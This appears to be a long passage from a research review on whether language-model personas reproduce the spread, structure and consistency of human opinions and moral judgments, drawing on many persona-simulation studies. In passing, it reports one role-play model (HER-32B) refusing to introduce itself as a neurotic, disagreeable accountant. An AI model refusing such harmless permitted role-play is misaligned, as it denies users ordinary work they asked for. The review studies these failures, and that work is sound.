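Political scientists use the word "constraint" for how strongly people's opinions on different issues are correlated. Constraint is high if, for example, you can predict someone's view of abortion from their view of gun control. Barrie and Cerina compared constraint among real respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey with constraint among personas with demographic traits, simulated by 28 language models. For both groups, they estimated the correlation between every pair of 52 attitude questions.

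They measured constraint in two ways. The first was the share of variance carried by the first principal component, the combination of questions on which respondents differ most. If everyone's opinions depended only on their place on a line from left to right, that component would carry all the variance. The second, effective dependence, uses the determinant of the table of correlations. The determinant is 1 when no two answers are correlated and 0 when some answers completely determine another. For two questions it equals one minus the squared correlation, so correlations of 0.3 and 0.8 give 0.91 and 0.36. Effective dependence responds to smaller clusters of linked opinions as well as the main pattern, which is all the first measure picks up.

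The personas' opinions were substantially more constrained than people's. When Barrie and Cerina accounted for demographic traits, constraint fell much further for the personas than for people. So the links between a persona's opinions came largely from the traits it was assigned, as one would expect if models guess every answer from the same few facts. Real people's opinions are also linked for other reasons, such as their upbringing or the arguments they have heard.

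The models also overemphasised the main dimension of disagreement and missed smaller ones. Someone may hold strict views on sexual morality, support generous welfare and oppose the death penalty. This combination is familiar among Catholics but doesn't fit on a single left-right scale, so a panel of personas is likely to lack such people.

Park and colleagues' figures suggest that personas resemble people more closely when given interviews and survey answers than when given demographic facts. In their survey data, the first component explained 14% of the variance in people's answers, compared with 24% for personas with interviews and survey answers and 43% for personas with demographic facts. The average correlation between attitudes and political ideology was 0.26 for people, 0.38 for personas with the fuller information and 0.57 for those with demographic facts.

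Models do capture much about which opinions go together. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (2025), GPT-4o reproduced correlations between people's attitudes and predicted some of a person's attitudes from others, even when the topics had no obvious similarity. Its predictions were based on a person's other attitudes, whereas Barrie and Cerina's personas included only demographic traits.

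### Majorities that swallow the minority

*Das Man* is the philosopher Martin Heidegger's term for the anonymous "they" in phrases such as "they say". Li, Li and Qiu (2025) argue in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* that a model given a persona states the opinion that "they" hold in that persona's group. The researchers created 395 personas from combinations of sex, race, education and religion in a 2020 American election survey. They then asked GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 when the law should permit abortion and what to do about unauthorised immigrants.

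Li and colleagues read off the probability that the model assigned to each option instead of sampling answers, so temperature can't explain their results as it might in Shi and Haupt's study of philosophers. They then calculated the variation ratio, the share of a group that does not choose its most popular option. If 70% of Catholic women with a degree choose the same option, the ratio is 0.3.

On abortion, the ratio was below 0.05 in 40% of the real subgroups and 80% of those GPT-4 simulated. On immigration, the figures were 30% and nearly 100%. The true difference is probably larger. The survey had 6,475 respondents, an average of 16 per subgroup, and many subgroups must have been much smaller. A subgroup with one respondent is always unanimous, so very small subgroups make the real population look more uniform than it is.

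The usual measure of accuracy would not reveal this problem. Li and colleagues calculated the chance that an answer drawn from the model matches one drawn from a real member of the same subgroup. On abortion, GPT-4 scored 0.49, averaged across subgroups weighted by size. A perfect simulation, with the same spread of answers as the real people, would score only 0.44 because people in the same subgroup disagree. Always giving each subgroup's most popular answer would score 0.56. GPT-4 scored higher than a perfect simulation would because it overstated the majority.

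The study also tests structural consistency. Counting all the women in a real survey together gives the same result as counting Catholic women, Protestant women and so on separately and adding them up, but with a model the two results can differ greatly. When the prompts gave GPT-4's personas only a sex, a race and an education, the dominant answer was that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion. When the prompts also gave a religion, the dominant answer across the same population was that the law should permit abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger. In the real survey, about half of respondents chose the first answer and 23% chose the second.

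The word "Catholic" or "Protestant" in a prompt about abortion probably prompted stereotyped answers. A researcher could have obtained either majority by choosing how much to tell the model. The answers on immigration were more consistent, mainly because nearly every persona gave the same answer. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* also found that demographic personas changed most answers very little but seriously distorted the answers to a few questions and those of underrepresented subgroups. A researcher who checked only a handful of questions could easily miss these distortions.

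### Labels or interviews, averages or people

The favourable and unfavourable results are compatible, because the studies gave models different information and scored different things.

| Study | Information about the person | What the study scored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dillion and colleagues | None | Average moral ratings | Correlation of 0.95 |
| Arbel | Invented profile | Direction of average effects | Mostly right, sizes often wrong |
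| Park and colleagues | Two-hour interview | Individuals' survey answers | 69.4% matched, against 79.5% for the people themselves |
| Peng and colleagues | Over 500 answers | Differences between individuals on new questions | Correlation of 0.20 |
| Barrie and Cerina | Demographic traits | Links between views | Too tight |
| Li and colleagues | Up to four demographic facts | Spread within subgroups and consistency between levels | Too narrow, and inconsistent on abortion |

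Averages are the easiest to reproduce, and models can often match them, or at least get their order right, without knowing anything about the people. Predicting individuals takes information about them, preferably about something close to the question. The spread of opinions and the way they fit together are the hardest to reproduce from labels alone. Interviews and survey answers raised the spread of Park and colleagues' personas from 70% of the human standard deviation to 87%, and closed about half or more of the gap on each measure of how opinions fit together, but none of these distortions disappeared. Park and colleagues warn that a simulation can predict each person well and still misrepresent the population.

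Little of this evidence is directly about moral judgment. Dillion's and Grizzard's groups asked about right and wrong, but they compared models with average human answers. Arbel's cases involve blame, consent and fairness, but the comparisons are again mostly with averages. The General Social Survey includes questions about gender roles, religion and race relations, where moral views matter, and many questions where they don't. The two questions in the *Das Man* study are about what the law should be, and someone can think abortion is wrong without wanting to ban it. None of the studies scored the reasons people give.

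An experiment is still needed to test whether long interviews help a model predict people's moral judgments, and it would not be difficult to run. Researchers could return to people who have already given such interviews, ask them to judge a set of contested dilemmas and explain their verdicts, and repeat the exercise two weeks later. They could then compare each person's answers with those of a model given the interview and those of the same model given only demographic facts. Results from the economic games suggest that interviews may help less with moral judgments than with political views.

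## Do different personas give the same moral answers? A test with 1,144 personas

Interviews with real people produced the most accurate simulated laypeople, but inventing personas is much cheaper. An invented persona's answers can't be compared with those of a real counterpart, though a large set of personas can still show whether a model treats different characters as different people. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models for persona collapse with 1,144 invented characters, and none of the models produced a population that resembled a real one.

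### The personas and their tasks

Each persona combines 26 attributes, including age, religion, occupation, politics, medical history, hobbies and a level (high, neutral or low) for each of five personality traits. Xiao and colleagues sampled 2,000 combinations and discarded 856 that were incomplete or contradictory, such as a five-year-old accountant. They deliberately kept unusual but possible combinations, such as a neurotic and disagreeable accountant.

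The models played every persona in three tasks. They answered a personality questionnaire by rating 44 statements from 1 to 5. They judged 131 everyday quarrels, rating on a five-point scale whether the narrator or the other people were in the wrong. They also introduced themselves in their own words, three times per persona. Xiao and colleagues could compare the personas' questionnaire answers with those of 2,058 Americans from the Twin-2K-500 dataset.

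Four of the models are general-purpose: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The other four are role-play models, including CoSER-Llama-8B, which is Llama 3.1 8B trained further on literary characters.

### Measuring collapse

Each persona's 44 answers define a point in a 44-dimensional space, where personas who answer alike lie close together. The real participants form a cloud in this space, and a good simulation would cover the same region with a similar distribution of points.

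Coverage is the share of real people who have a persona near them:

coverage = (number of people whose nearest persona is within r_k) / (number of people)

Here r_k is the distance from a person to the k-th closest other participant, so a persona counts as near if it is about as close as that person's human neighbours. If k is 5, even a second sample of 1,144 real people would score about 0.89, because by chance some participants would have no close match.

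A population can have good coverage and still sit in tight clumps. The Hopkins statistic detects this by comparing two distances. One, u, runs from a randomly chosen spot in the region the personas occupy to the nearest persona. The other, w, runs from a randomly chosen persona to its nearest neighbour. After many such choices,

H = Σu / (Σu + Σw)

If the personas are scattered at random, the two sums are about equal and H is about 0.5. If they form clumps, most random spots are far from any persona while the personas are close to each other, so H approaches 1.

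Local intrinsic dimension estimates how many independent ways neighbouring personas differ from one another. On a line, doubling the distance you search doubles the number of neighbours you find. On a flat surface it gives you four times as many, and in d dimensions 2^d times as many. If r_1 to r_k are the distances from a persona to its k nearest neighbours, the estimate is

dimension = 1 / (average of ln(r_k / r_i) for i from 1 to k − 1)

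The effective number of options describes the answers to one question and needs no human comparison. If p_c is the share of personas who choose option c,

E = 1 / Σ p_c²

Suppose 60% of the personas answer 2, 30% answer 3 and 10% answer 4. The squares of these shares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 0.46, so E is 1/0.46, or about 2.17. The personas used three options, but their answers are only slightly more varied than an even split between two. E is 1 if everyone agrees and 5 if all five options are equally popular.

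| Respondents | Coverage | Hopkins statistic | Local dimension | Options used, personality | Options used, moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | 3.69 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 2.98 | 1.20 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 3.23 | 1.83 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 2.35 | 1.95 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 | 3.02 | 2.01 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 4.49 | 2.86 |
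| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 3.36 | 2.99 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 3.58 | 3.21 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 1.36 | 4.27 |

The first four measures in the table are for the personality questionnaire, and one number isn't enough because a model can do well on one measure and badly on another. Qwen3-4B's personas were close to most real people but varied in only half as many ways as people do. MiniMax-M2-Her's personas were evenly spread and varied in more ways than people do, but resembled almost nobody in the human sample. CoSER-Llama-8B's personas used only the answers 1, 3 and 5, and chose 3 about 84% of the time. A random point in the answer space was ten times as far from the nearest of these personas as they were from each other, compared with 1.3 times for people.

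When Xiao and colleagues increased the number of personas from 50 to 1,100, coverage and dimension rose slowly and stayed far below the human figures.

### The moral answers

The quarrels come from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) selected these 131 for *Synthetic Socratic Debates* because the people who judged them disagreed, with an average verdict midway between the two sides.

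That gives a rough standard, although nobody has put the five-point question to a human sample. If half of a group blames the narrator and half blames the others, E cannot be lower than 2. Three of the eight models averaged below 2. Qwen3-4B averaged 1.20, which is the value E would have if 91% of the personas gave one answer and 9% gave another. On 17 of the 131 quarrels, all 1,144 of its personas gave the same answer, although real people had been divided.

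CoSER-Llama-8B had the widest spread on moral questions, 4.27 options out of 5, even though its personality answers were the most collapsed. Qwen3-4B had the best coverage on personality but the least variety on moral questions. So a good result on a personality questionnaire doesn't mean that a model's personas will give varied moral answers.

The verdicts were almost unrelated to the personas' politics. Averaged over the quarrels, political ideology explained between 0.2% and 0.5% of the variation in a model's answers. Because the personas belong to four political groups, randomly shuffled group labels would explain about 0.26% of the variation on average (3 divided by 1,143). Ideology explained 0.3% or less in six of the eight models.

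A low figure may be realistic, because conservatives and liberals may well agree about who behaved badly at a wedding, and demographic facts seldom explain much about real individuals. The figure does show that the models weren't sorting the personas into political camps, whereas the models in the *Das Man* study seem to have sorted believers that way on abortion. If a persona's politics don't affect its verdicts, something else must account for the differences between personas.

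### Variety that belongs to nobody

A program that answered at random would use all five options about equally, and its answers would have a high local dimension, so it would look like a very diverse population by these measures. CoSER-Llama-8B's moral answers come closest to this pattern, with the widest spread of any model and the highest dimension (45.3).

A panel of personas can disagree even when their verdicts don't reflect their characters. For example, a strict Calvinist might blame a woman for skipping her brother's wedding while an easygoing atheist defends her, and the two might swap sides when given the same case the next day. The panel would pass a test of variety both times, but anyone who used its vote to choose values for an AI system would be acting on chance. This is as much a failure as unanimity, and it is harder to notice because disagreement in a transcript looks like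 a good sign.

The published figures can't show how much of the moral variation is random. Gender, country and social class explained little more than politics did, but other attributes, such as religion or personality, might explain some of the rest. Asking every persona the same question again would settle this, because only differences that come from the character should persist.

Xiao and colleagues did repeat the self-introductions, and calculated how much of the variation in seven features of wording came from differences between personas. The share was 51% for Qwen3-4B, partly because the introductions followed a rigid template, 28% for CoSER-Llama-8B and 17% for MiniMax-M2-Her. Two introductions by the same MiniMax persona therefore differed almost as much as introductions by two different personas. Random variation could plausibly explain differences in the moral answers too.

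### Following the persona too well

On personality, Xiao and colleagues found that models that followed their instructions more closely tended to produce less lifelike populations. They measured how well each model followed its personas by the rank correlation between the assigned level of a trait and the score on the questionnaire. Five models exceeded 0.9, and the highest, Qwen3-32B, reached 0.94. With three equally common levels and few tied scores, a model would get about 0.94 if every "high" persona scored above every "neutral" one, and every "neutral" above every "low".

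These models exaggerated the difference between "high" and "low" personas. Cohen's d measures this difference as the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread within each group. Psychologists call a d of 2 huge, and for the five models it ranged from 7.7 to 13.7. Since the gap on a five-point scale can't exceed 4 points, a d of 13.7 means that the typical spread within each group was less than 0.3 points.

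The comparison with 2 is somewhat unfair, because that standard was not meant for groups defined by the trait itself. If we sorted real people by their own scores, and the scores followed a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds would differ by a d of about 4.1. All five models produce gaps well above that. They make everyone described as extraverted about equally extraverted, just as the philosopher personas made specialists too much alike.

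Lower accuracy doesn't restore variety either. MiniMax-M2-Her followed its personas worst, with a correlation of 0.41, and also had the lowest coverage. The trade-off isn't strict, since Qwen3-32B had the second-best coverage despite its extreme exaggeration. The models that followed their personas best lost the differences of degree within each type, a narrower problem than a general loss of variety.

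Training for role-play made the personality results worse. Coverage was 0.47 for Llama 3.1 8B but 0.16 for CoSER-Llama-8B, its role-play version, which also followed its personas less well. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B in a similar way to make CoSER-Qwen-32B, and coverage fell from 0.64 to 0.56. HER-32B, which adds reinforcement learning (training by reward) after a similar first stage, scored 0.38.

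The moral answers changed in the other direction, with the number of options used rising from 2.99 to 4.27 in the Llama pair and from 1.83 to 1.95 to 3.21 across the three Qwen models. The share explained by politics stayed at chance, so there is no sign that role-play training made the verdicts fit the characters better. After that training, HER-32B refused to introduce itself as one of the neurotic, disagreeable accountants. One reason it gave was that such a temperament might not suit a stable career in accounting.

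### Would larger models and real comparisons change the result?

Most of the models have between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and none is a general-purpose flagship from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Among the Qwen models, the larger ones used more of the answer options on the moral questions than the smallest did, but they exaggerated personality more. The human personality data used for comparison came only from Americans, while the personas came from several countries.

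The instructions may also have hidden some differences between personas. The prompt instructed each model to speak entirely from the persona's perspective, and then to judge the quarrel as "an impartial, third-person observer". A model could reasonably interpret the second instruction as a request to ignore the persona's values.

Liu and colleagues had already tested larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the same 131 quarrels, with 500 personas built from six attributes. Politics and personality had statistically significant effects. Right-wing authoritarian personas blamed the narrator most, and left-wing libertarians least. But with up to 65,500 judgments per model, even a tiny effect can be significant. In three of the four models, every group of personas leaned towards blaming the narrator, and the groups differed only in how much.

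The same models could change sides when their role gave them a stake in the quarrel. On a scale from 1 (the narrator is to blame) to 5 (the others are to blame), GPT-4o's average verdict was 2.72 when it judged as an outsider. The average rose to 3.30 when Liu and colleagues told it to imagine being the narrator, and fell to 1.82 when they told it to imagine being the narrator's opponent. Playing someone in the quarrel affected its verdicts more than playing a 60-year-old conservative did.

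*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) compares personas with human subgroups on moral reasoning, among other subjects. The correlation between how much the human subgroups disagreed and how much the corresponding personas differed was weak or negative. Adding attributes to a persona also made the model's internal representations of different personas more alike. In practical tasks, such as predicting who would click on an email, simple personas outperformed elaborate ones. Some of the collapse among Xiao and colleagues' personas may therefore come from giving the models 26 attributes at once.

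### Recognisable personas

Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) conclude in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* that the agents in their simulation express their assigned characters instead of all sounding alike. They built a social network in which five models played characters from Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, and collected 145,090 posts and comments. They then trained a simple statistical classifier to guess from the words which of 43 personas had written each one. It was right 32.6% of the time, compared with the 2.3% expected from guessing.

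In 92% of cases, the same method identified which of the five models had written a text. This is 4.6 times chance, but the two multiples aren't comparable because a classifier choosing among five can't exceed five times chance. A more direct comparison uses the average vocabulary of each model in each persona. The closest match was the same model playing a different persona in 92% of cases, and seldom a different model playing the same persona.

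The personas were recognisable mainly by what they wrote about. When Roytburg and Ippolito pooled each agent's posts and used a representation designed to capture style, they could identify the model 76% of the time but the persona only 22%. With representations of meaning, they could identify the persona 76% to 83% of the time. The prompts encouraged this by including up to five of the character's earlier posts. An agent whose past posts are about auditing smart contracts will keep writing about them, and a classifier can recognise it from little more than that topic.

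This is consistent with the moral results, because a classifier can recognize personas by their wording even when they all make the same moral judgment. In the case of the widow and the debt, it could tell the simulated rabbi from the simulated driver by vocabulary every time, yet both give the same advice, so the effective number of verdicts is 1.

The two studies each tested Qwen3-32B with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. On the social network, a classifier trained on its texts recognised the persona 22.3% of the time, about ten times chance. But on the quarrels, its personas used only 2.01 of the five options, and their politics explained only 0.3% of the variation. Averaged over the models, 89% of Xiao and colleagues' self-introductions mentioned the persona's gender, 86% the country and 57% the politics, so most of the models could describe the persona they had been assigned.

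So even if the personas on a moral panel seem like distinct characters, that is no evidence that their judgments differ. Researchers could test this better by having the personas write verdicts with reasons, removing references to their backgrounds, and checking whether anyone can still match the arguments to the personas.

### Stated values shift more than verdicts

Personas do change a model's answers to questions about values in general. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) gave 15 models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a set of 30 questions about how much weight a person gives to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Each model answered every question ten times as each of 100 personas, on a scale from 0 to 5.

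The repeats let Costa and colleagues separate the character from chance. Their measure of moral susceptibility takes each persona's average answer to a question and calculates the standard deviation of those averages across personas. Moral robustness concerns how steadily one persona answers:

S = average over questions of the standard deviation between personas

R = 1 / (average standard deviation between a persona's repeated answers)

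S ranged from 0.66 to 1.04 points. R ranged from 3.3 for the least steady models to 108 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a persona's repeated answers typically varied by 0.3 points in those models and by 0.01 in Claude. Even in the least steady models, answers varied more than twice as much between personas as between one persona's repeats. The low temperature setting of 0.1 helped keep the repeats alike.

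Individual personas could move the answers a long way. These are averages over the models for three that Costa and colleagues picked because their effects were large:

| Persona | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 4.41 | 2.53 | 2.55 | 1.95 |
| No. 25 | 4.20 | 3.61 | 3.96 | 4.58 | 4.40 |
| No. 75 | 4.12 | 4.66 | 4.74 | 3.18 | 3.03 |
| No. 86 | 2.91 | 3.51 | 1.63 | 1.64 | 1.02 |

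Persona 25 scores nearly three points higher than persona 86 on concern for authority, on a five-point range, so the personas do not share a single moral outlook. Costa and colleagues did not compare the personas with people, so the personas may differ from one another less than people do, or more, since a description can suggest a stereotype.

These results look much better than those for the quarrels, perhaps partly because the models were different and mostly larger. The questions were also easier to answer in character. A model can tell from a description that someone respects authority and then agree that authority matters. To judge a quarrel, it has to work out what respect for authority implies about a borrowed car or an uninvited guest. Nunes and colleagues found that models' stated values are a poor guide to their concrete judgments, which suggests that this is the step where models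 fail to stay in character. Giving the same personas both the questionnaire and the quarrels, with repeats, would test that explanation.

### Staying in character

Personas on a panel that deliberates need to stay consistent throughout the conversation. For *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 conversations in which a model played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) telling a friend about the school day. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. After every four turns, four judge models rated the student's recent behaviour on a clinical symptom scale from 0 to 54.

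With no reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 at the start to 7.6 after 28 turns, only 14 of which were the student's. Reminding the model of its persona slowed the later decline by 22% to 27%, and repeating the full description slowed it by 35% to 38%. In the best method, another model identified which behaviours were fading and wrote a new instruction about them. This slowed the decline by 87%, but the score still ended at 18.9.

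The size of the fall in current models is a warning, even though ADHD is not a moral outlook and real students, whom the study did not test, might also show fewer symptoms as a conversation goes on. The concern is greater because earlier research cited by Leins and colleagues found that models can still describe themselves in character when asked directly, after their spontaneous behaviour has drifted. An organiser who checked a simulated priest by asking about his beliefs might get the right answer from a persona that had stopped arguing like a priest.

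### Agreeing too quickly

Drift can happen even with a neutral partner. In a panel, the other members add pressure to agree, and we can compare the models' discussions with human ones. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) had 2,788 Americans discuss controversial statements, such as "Euthanasia can be justified", in groups of four. Participants recorded a private opinion before and after discussing the statement with each of the other three in turn. The study also gave models each participant's demographic facts, first opinion and reasons for it, and had these digital twins hold the same discussions.

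Without further training, the twins' opinions converged much more than the people's did. Chuang and colleagues then fine-tuned three small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, on the human discussions. This brought convergence closer to the human level, even for groups and topics that were not in the training data. The fine-tuned twins still differed from people in how their opinions changed.

Which panel members change their verdicts may depend on the models playing them. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had pairs of models without personas debate 1,000 Reddit quarrels. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed at first on about a third, and reached consensus on 72% of those. When both models answered at the same time, Claude changed its verdict in 28.2% of all the quarrels and GPT-4.1 in only 3.1%. When the models answered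 in turn, GPT-4.1 became highly responsive to others' earlier answers. If different models play the members of a panel, a persona could win the argument because of its model or its place in the speaking order.

It might also get more attention. In Roytburg and Ippolito's networks with four models, an agent's model explained 31.7% of the variation in how many comments its posts got, and its persona explained 5.6%.

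In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested mixing models and twelve other remedies for sameness, including changes to the personas and training for diversity, and none reliably helped. Their agents talked without a set topic for 200 to 1,000 rounds. The agents' vocabulary kept growing, but the meaning of what they said stayed close to where it began, and Reddit discussions matched for topic and length were more diverse. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased Phi-4's vocabulary about 36-fold, but its texts moved less far in meaning than at 0.

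This narrowing matters less in a panel debating one question, because the panel is supposed to stay on the subject. Kong and colleagues also found it when a single model talked to itself, which fits Jang and colleagues' finding that most groups of agents reached nearly the same result without hearing each other. Some of what looks like persuasion probably happens simply because a model keeps writing.

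Agents may also agree in public without giving up their original view. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of four models whose agents had yielded to a majority on factual questions. When agents could not see their earlier answers, those that gave in still internally represented the fact behind their original answer. Hiding the earlier answer also raised the rate at which one small model gave in from 8% to 89%. If moral questions work the same way, an organiser could reduce premature agreement by having each persona record a verdict privately before the debate and keeping that verdict in its instructions while the others speak.

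## What the generic model voice says, and where it comes from

When a model fails to maintain a persona, it reverts to its default views. Those views therefore determine whose opinions a panel of personas would favour, even though nobody chose them. Researchers can measure the default views by giving models questionnaires without assigning a persona.

### A default view of the world

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) tested eight models from six companies, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.3, with two questionnaires written for people. One of them, the Primals Inventory, uses 18 statements to measure very general beliefs about the world. It gives scores from 0 to 5 for how safe, enticing (full of things worth exploring) and alive (having intentions instead of running like a machine) a respondent thinks the world is, and an overall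 score for how good they think it is. The human norms come from 5,171 adults, most of them American.

On average, the models scored below people on all four scales, with the largest gap on "alive" and the smallest on "enticing". The models also differed from one another less than people do. Claude Opus 5 was an exception to the low scores, close to the human average on every scale except "alive". Rewording all 18 statements changed the scores by only 0.15 points on average, so the low scores don't depend on the exact wording. Someone who thinks the universe has a purpose would presumably score high on "alive", so a model would have to move further from its default answers to simulate a believer than a sceptic.

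The other questionnaire has 42 multiple-choice questions about human nature, knowledge, morality and society, with 119 possible positions. All eight models agreed every time on 53 of those positions, either always choosing them or never choosing them. That count exaggerates the agreement, because when every model picks the same one of three options, it counts as three positions. The rate of disagreement is a more useful measure. Answers from two models made by rival companies differed on 22% of questions, compared with 13% for two answers from the same model.

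The models' answers agreed that people are equal and depend on one another, that the social order is unjust, that cooperation and harmony with nature are right, and that life is worth living. They differed on whether morality has a source beyond the human world and whether tradition is a source of knowledge. A conservative cleric would have firm answers to both questions, so the starting point for simulating him may depend on which company's model is used. The questionnaire has no human norms for comparison, and some of the agreement may be on matters where most people would also agree.

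The instruction "You are a philosopher." had no effect on the four world-belief scores and changed few answers to the other questionnaire. Calling the model a tax accountant changed more, and calling it a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes changed the most. Philosophers may not differ much from other people in how safe or alive they find the world, so the unchanged world-belief scores aren't necessarily a failure. But they do show that a one-line label can leave the model's default scores unchanged.

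Conversation had a larger effect. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had two copies of a model exchange 60 messages with no set topic, then gave the model the questionnaires with the conversation still in its context. Its answers moved towards the view that truth and morality are relative. A debate on a set question might not have this effect, but if it did, a simulated priest would become less like a priest as the debate went on, whatever the other members argued.

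### A moral tilt towards care and fairness

When Costa and colleagues gave the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to their 15 models without a persona, 14 scored higher on both care and fairness than on loyalty, authority or purity. Most people do the same, so the size of the difference matters. The human scores in the table come from an earlier survey, which Park and colleagues reported in their study of GPT-3.5. The last column is the average of the first two scores minus the average of the other three.

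| Respondents | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 3.93 | 4.04 | 2.06 | 1.88 | 1.44 | 2.2 |
| Moderates | 3.68 | 3.77 | 2.56 | 2.37 | 2.09 | 1.4 |
| Conservatives | 3.48 | 3.44 | 3.03 | 2.81 | 2.88 | 0.6 |
| 15 models, no persona | 4.11 | 4.41 | 2.53 | 2.55 | 1.95 | 1.9 |
| Models as a "traditionalist" | 4.20 | 3.61 | 3.96 | 4.58 | 4.40 | −0.4 |

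By this measure, the models fall between liberals and moderates, somewhat closer to the liberals. The comparison is rough because the human scores use only half of the questionnaire.

Models show the same tilt when they judge particular acts. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had 21 models rate the wrongness of acts in 116 short scenes that a representative sample of Americans had already rated. The models were harsher than people on unfair acts, such as copying a classmate's exam answers, and more lenient on disloyal ones, such as joking with competitors about how badly one's company did last year. They were also more lenient on defying authority and on acts people find degrading. Within each company's range, the larger and more capable models were further from the human averages, so the tilt may not disappear as models improve.

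This generic voice isn't universal, though. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, tested six small open models in Norwegian. Qwen3-14B scored 26.7 on purity, on a scale from 6 to 36, where Norwegians averaged 20.0. Three of the six failed an attention check, and some models gave flat answers that looked close to the human average but didn't track the content of the questions. The language of the prompt matters too. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that models scored lower on loyalty and authority than on care in English, but had flatter profiles in Arabic and Spanish.

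Suppose a parish asks a conservative priest whether an unmarried couple who live together may run its youth group. He would give weight to the Church's authority, sexual purity and the example the couple set. The model's default voice would give more weight to whether anyone is harmed and whether the rule is fair to the couple. If the persona changes only the vocabulary and the default still determines how these considerations are weighed, the simulated priest will quote scripture but allow the couple to run the group.

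A persona can also make a model's answers too extreme. The "traditionalist" in the table, one of the personas that moved Costa and colleagues' models furthest, is described only as "A traditionalist who firmly believes Christmas should be celebrated only in December". With just this opinion about Christmas in the description, the models' answers showed a concern for authority 1.8 points above that of the average conservative. A simulated cleric could therefore sound like a caricature when asked about his principles and like a moderate liberal when asked about the youth group, and averaging the two errors would not make the simulation accurate.

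### How the default argues

In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared models with people who had written about the same public controversies. Their main source was Room for Debate, a *New York Times* series in which editors invited several writers to answer the same question in short essays. The researchers took 1,039 essays from 195 debates and had five models, each from a different company, answer the same questions. Another model then identified each essay's main argument and judged which arguments were substantially the same.

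Among the human writers, 65.3% of main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% among the models. In the debate over whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping essential hygiene while giving up the anxious pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine human writers said something similar. The others had different concerns, and one of them wrote about religious purification as a search for the sacred.

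The contrast is somewhat exaggerated. Kim and colleagues used one representative argument for each model, which removes the variety among that model's answers, and the newspaper's editors presumably chose writers who would disagree. But the gap was also large in longer essays from the *Boston Review*, at 78.6% for people and 18.4% for models.

Asking a model for a set of essays that differed as much as possible helped only partly. Each model then covered between 50% and 55% of the distinct human arguments, and many of its new arguments were ones no human writer had made. All five models together found 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but 67.8% of those that only one person had made. The positions missed by someone who relies on models to list the sides of a moral dispute will therefore mostly be unusual ones.

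On questions with two clear sides, the models' essays also took a strong position less often than human essays did (63.4% compared with 76.1%). People supported their claims with particular cases, such as the flood defences that failed in Hurricane Sandy, while models relied more on general principles and unnamed research. The models' essays were also more than twice as likely as human essays to go straight from a supporting point to a proposal.

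Models also cite a narrow range of moral considerations. According to *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), ten values made up 81.6% of those that models cited when explaining their moral judgments, while people's explanations were less concentrated.

Philosophers had complained about this manner two years before Kim and colleagues measured it. For *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 professional philosophers at American universities, some of whom tried GPT-4 during the interview. The philosophers called the models "boring", "anodyne", "bland" and "cowardly". They found them neutral and detached, but also servile and incurious. They wanted someone to think with, and they valued colleagues who listened charitably but also pushed an idea further. A panel needs members like that too. These models are long out of date, but the weaker positions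 in the 2026 essays suggest that some of the complaint still applies.

### The "correct answer" effect

GPT-3.5, an early model, could by default give the same answer in nearly every run. Park and colleagues ran each of their psychology studies on it about a thousand times, at a temperature of 1, which normally lets answers vary. If at least 99% of the runs gave the same answer, they called that answer "correct", in quotation marks because the model had answered a contested question as if it had one right answer.

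One question was whether it is permissible to push a large man in front of a trolley to save five people. The model answered no in all 1,030 runs, whereas 17% of people in a large international study said yes. Park and colleagues then gave the model random combinations of age, race, religion and education, and it still answered no in all 982 runs. Its answers did vary when the choice was to divert the trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, which it judged permissible in 36% of runs.

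A model's near-uniform answers can reflect the order of the options rather than a stable view. When Park and colleagues asked a model about its political identity, it chose the most conservative option in 99.6% of runs. When they reversed the order of the options, it chose the most liberal one in 99.3% of runs. In both cases it was picking the last option on the list. Its moral-foundations scores hardly changed, and under both orders they were closer to those of conservatives and moderates than to those of liberals.

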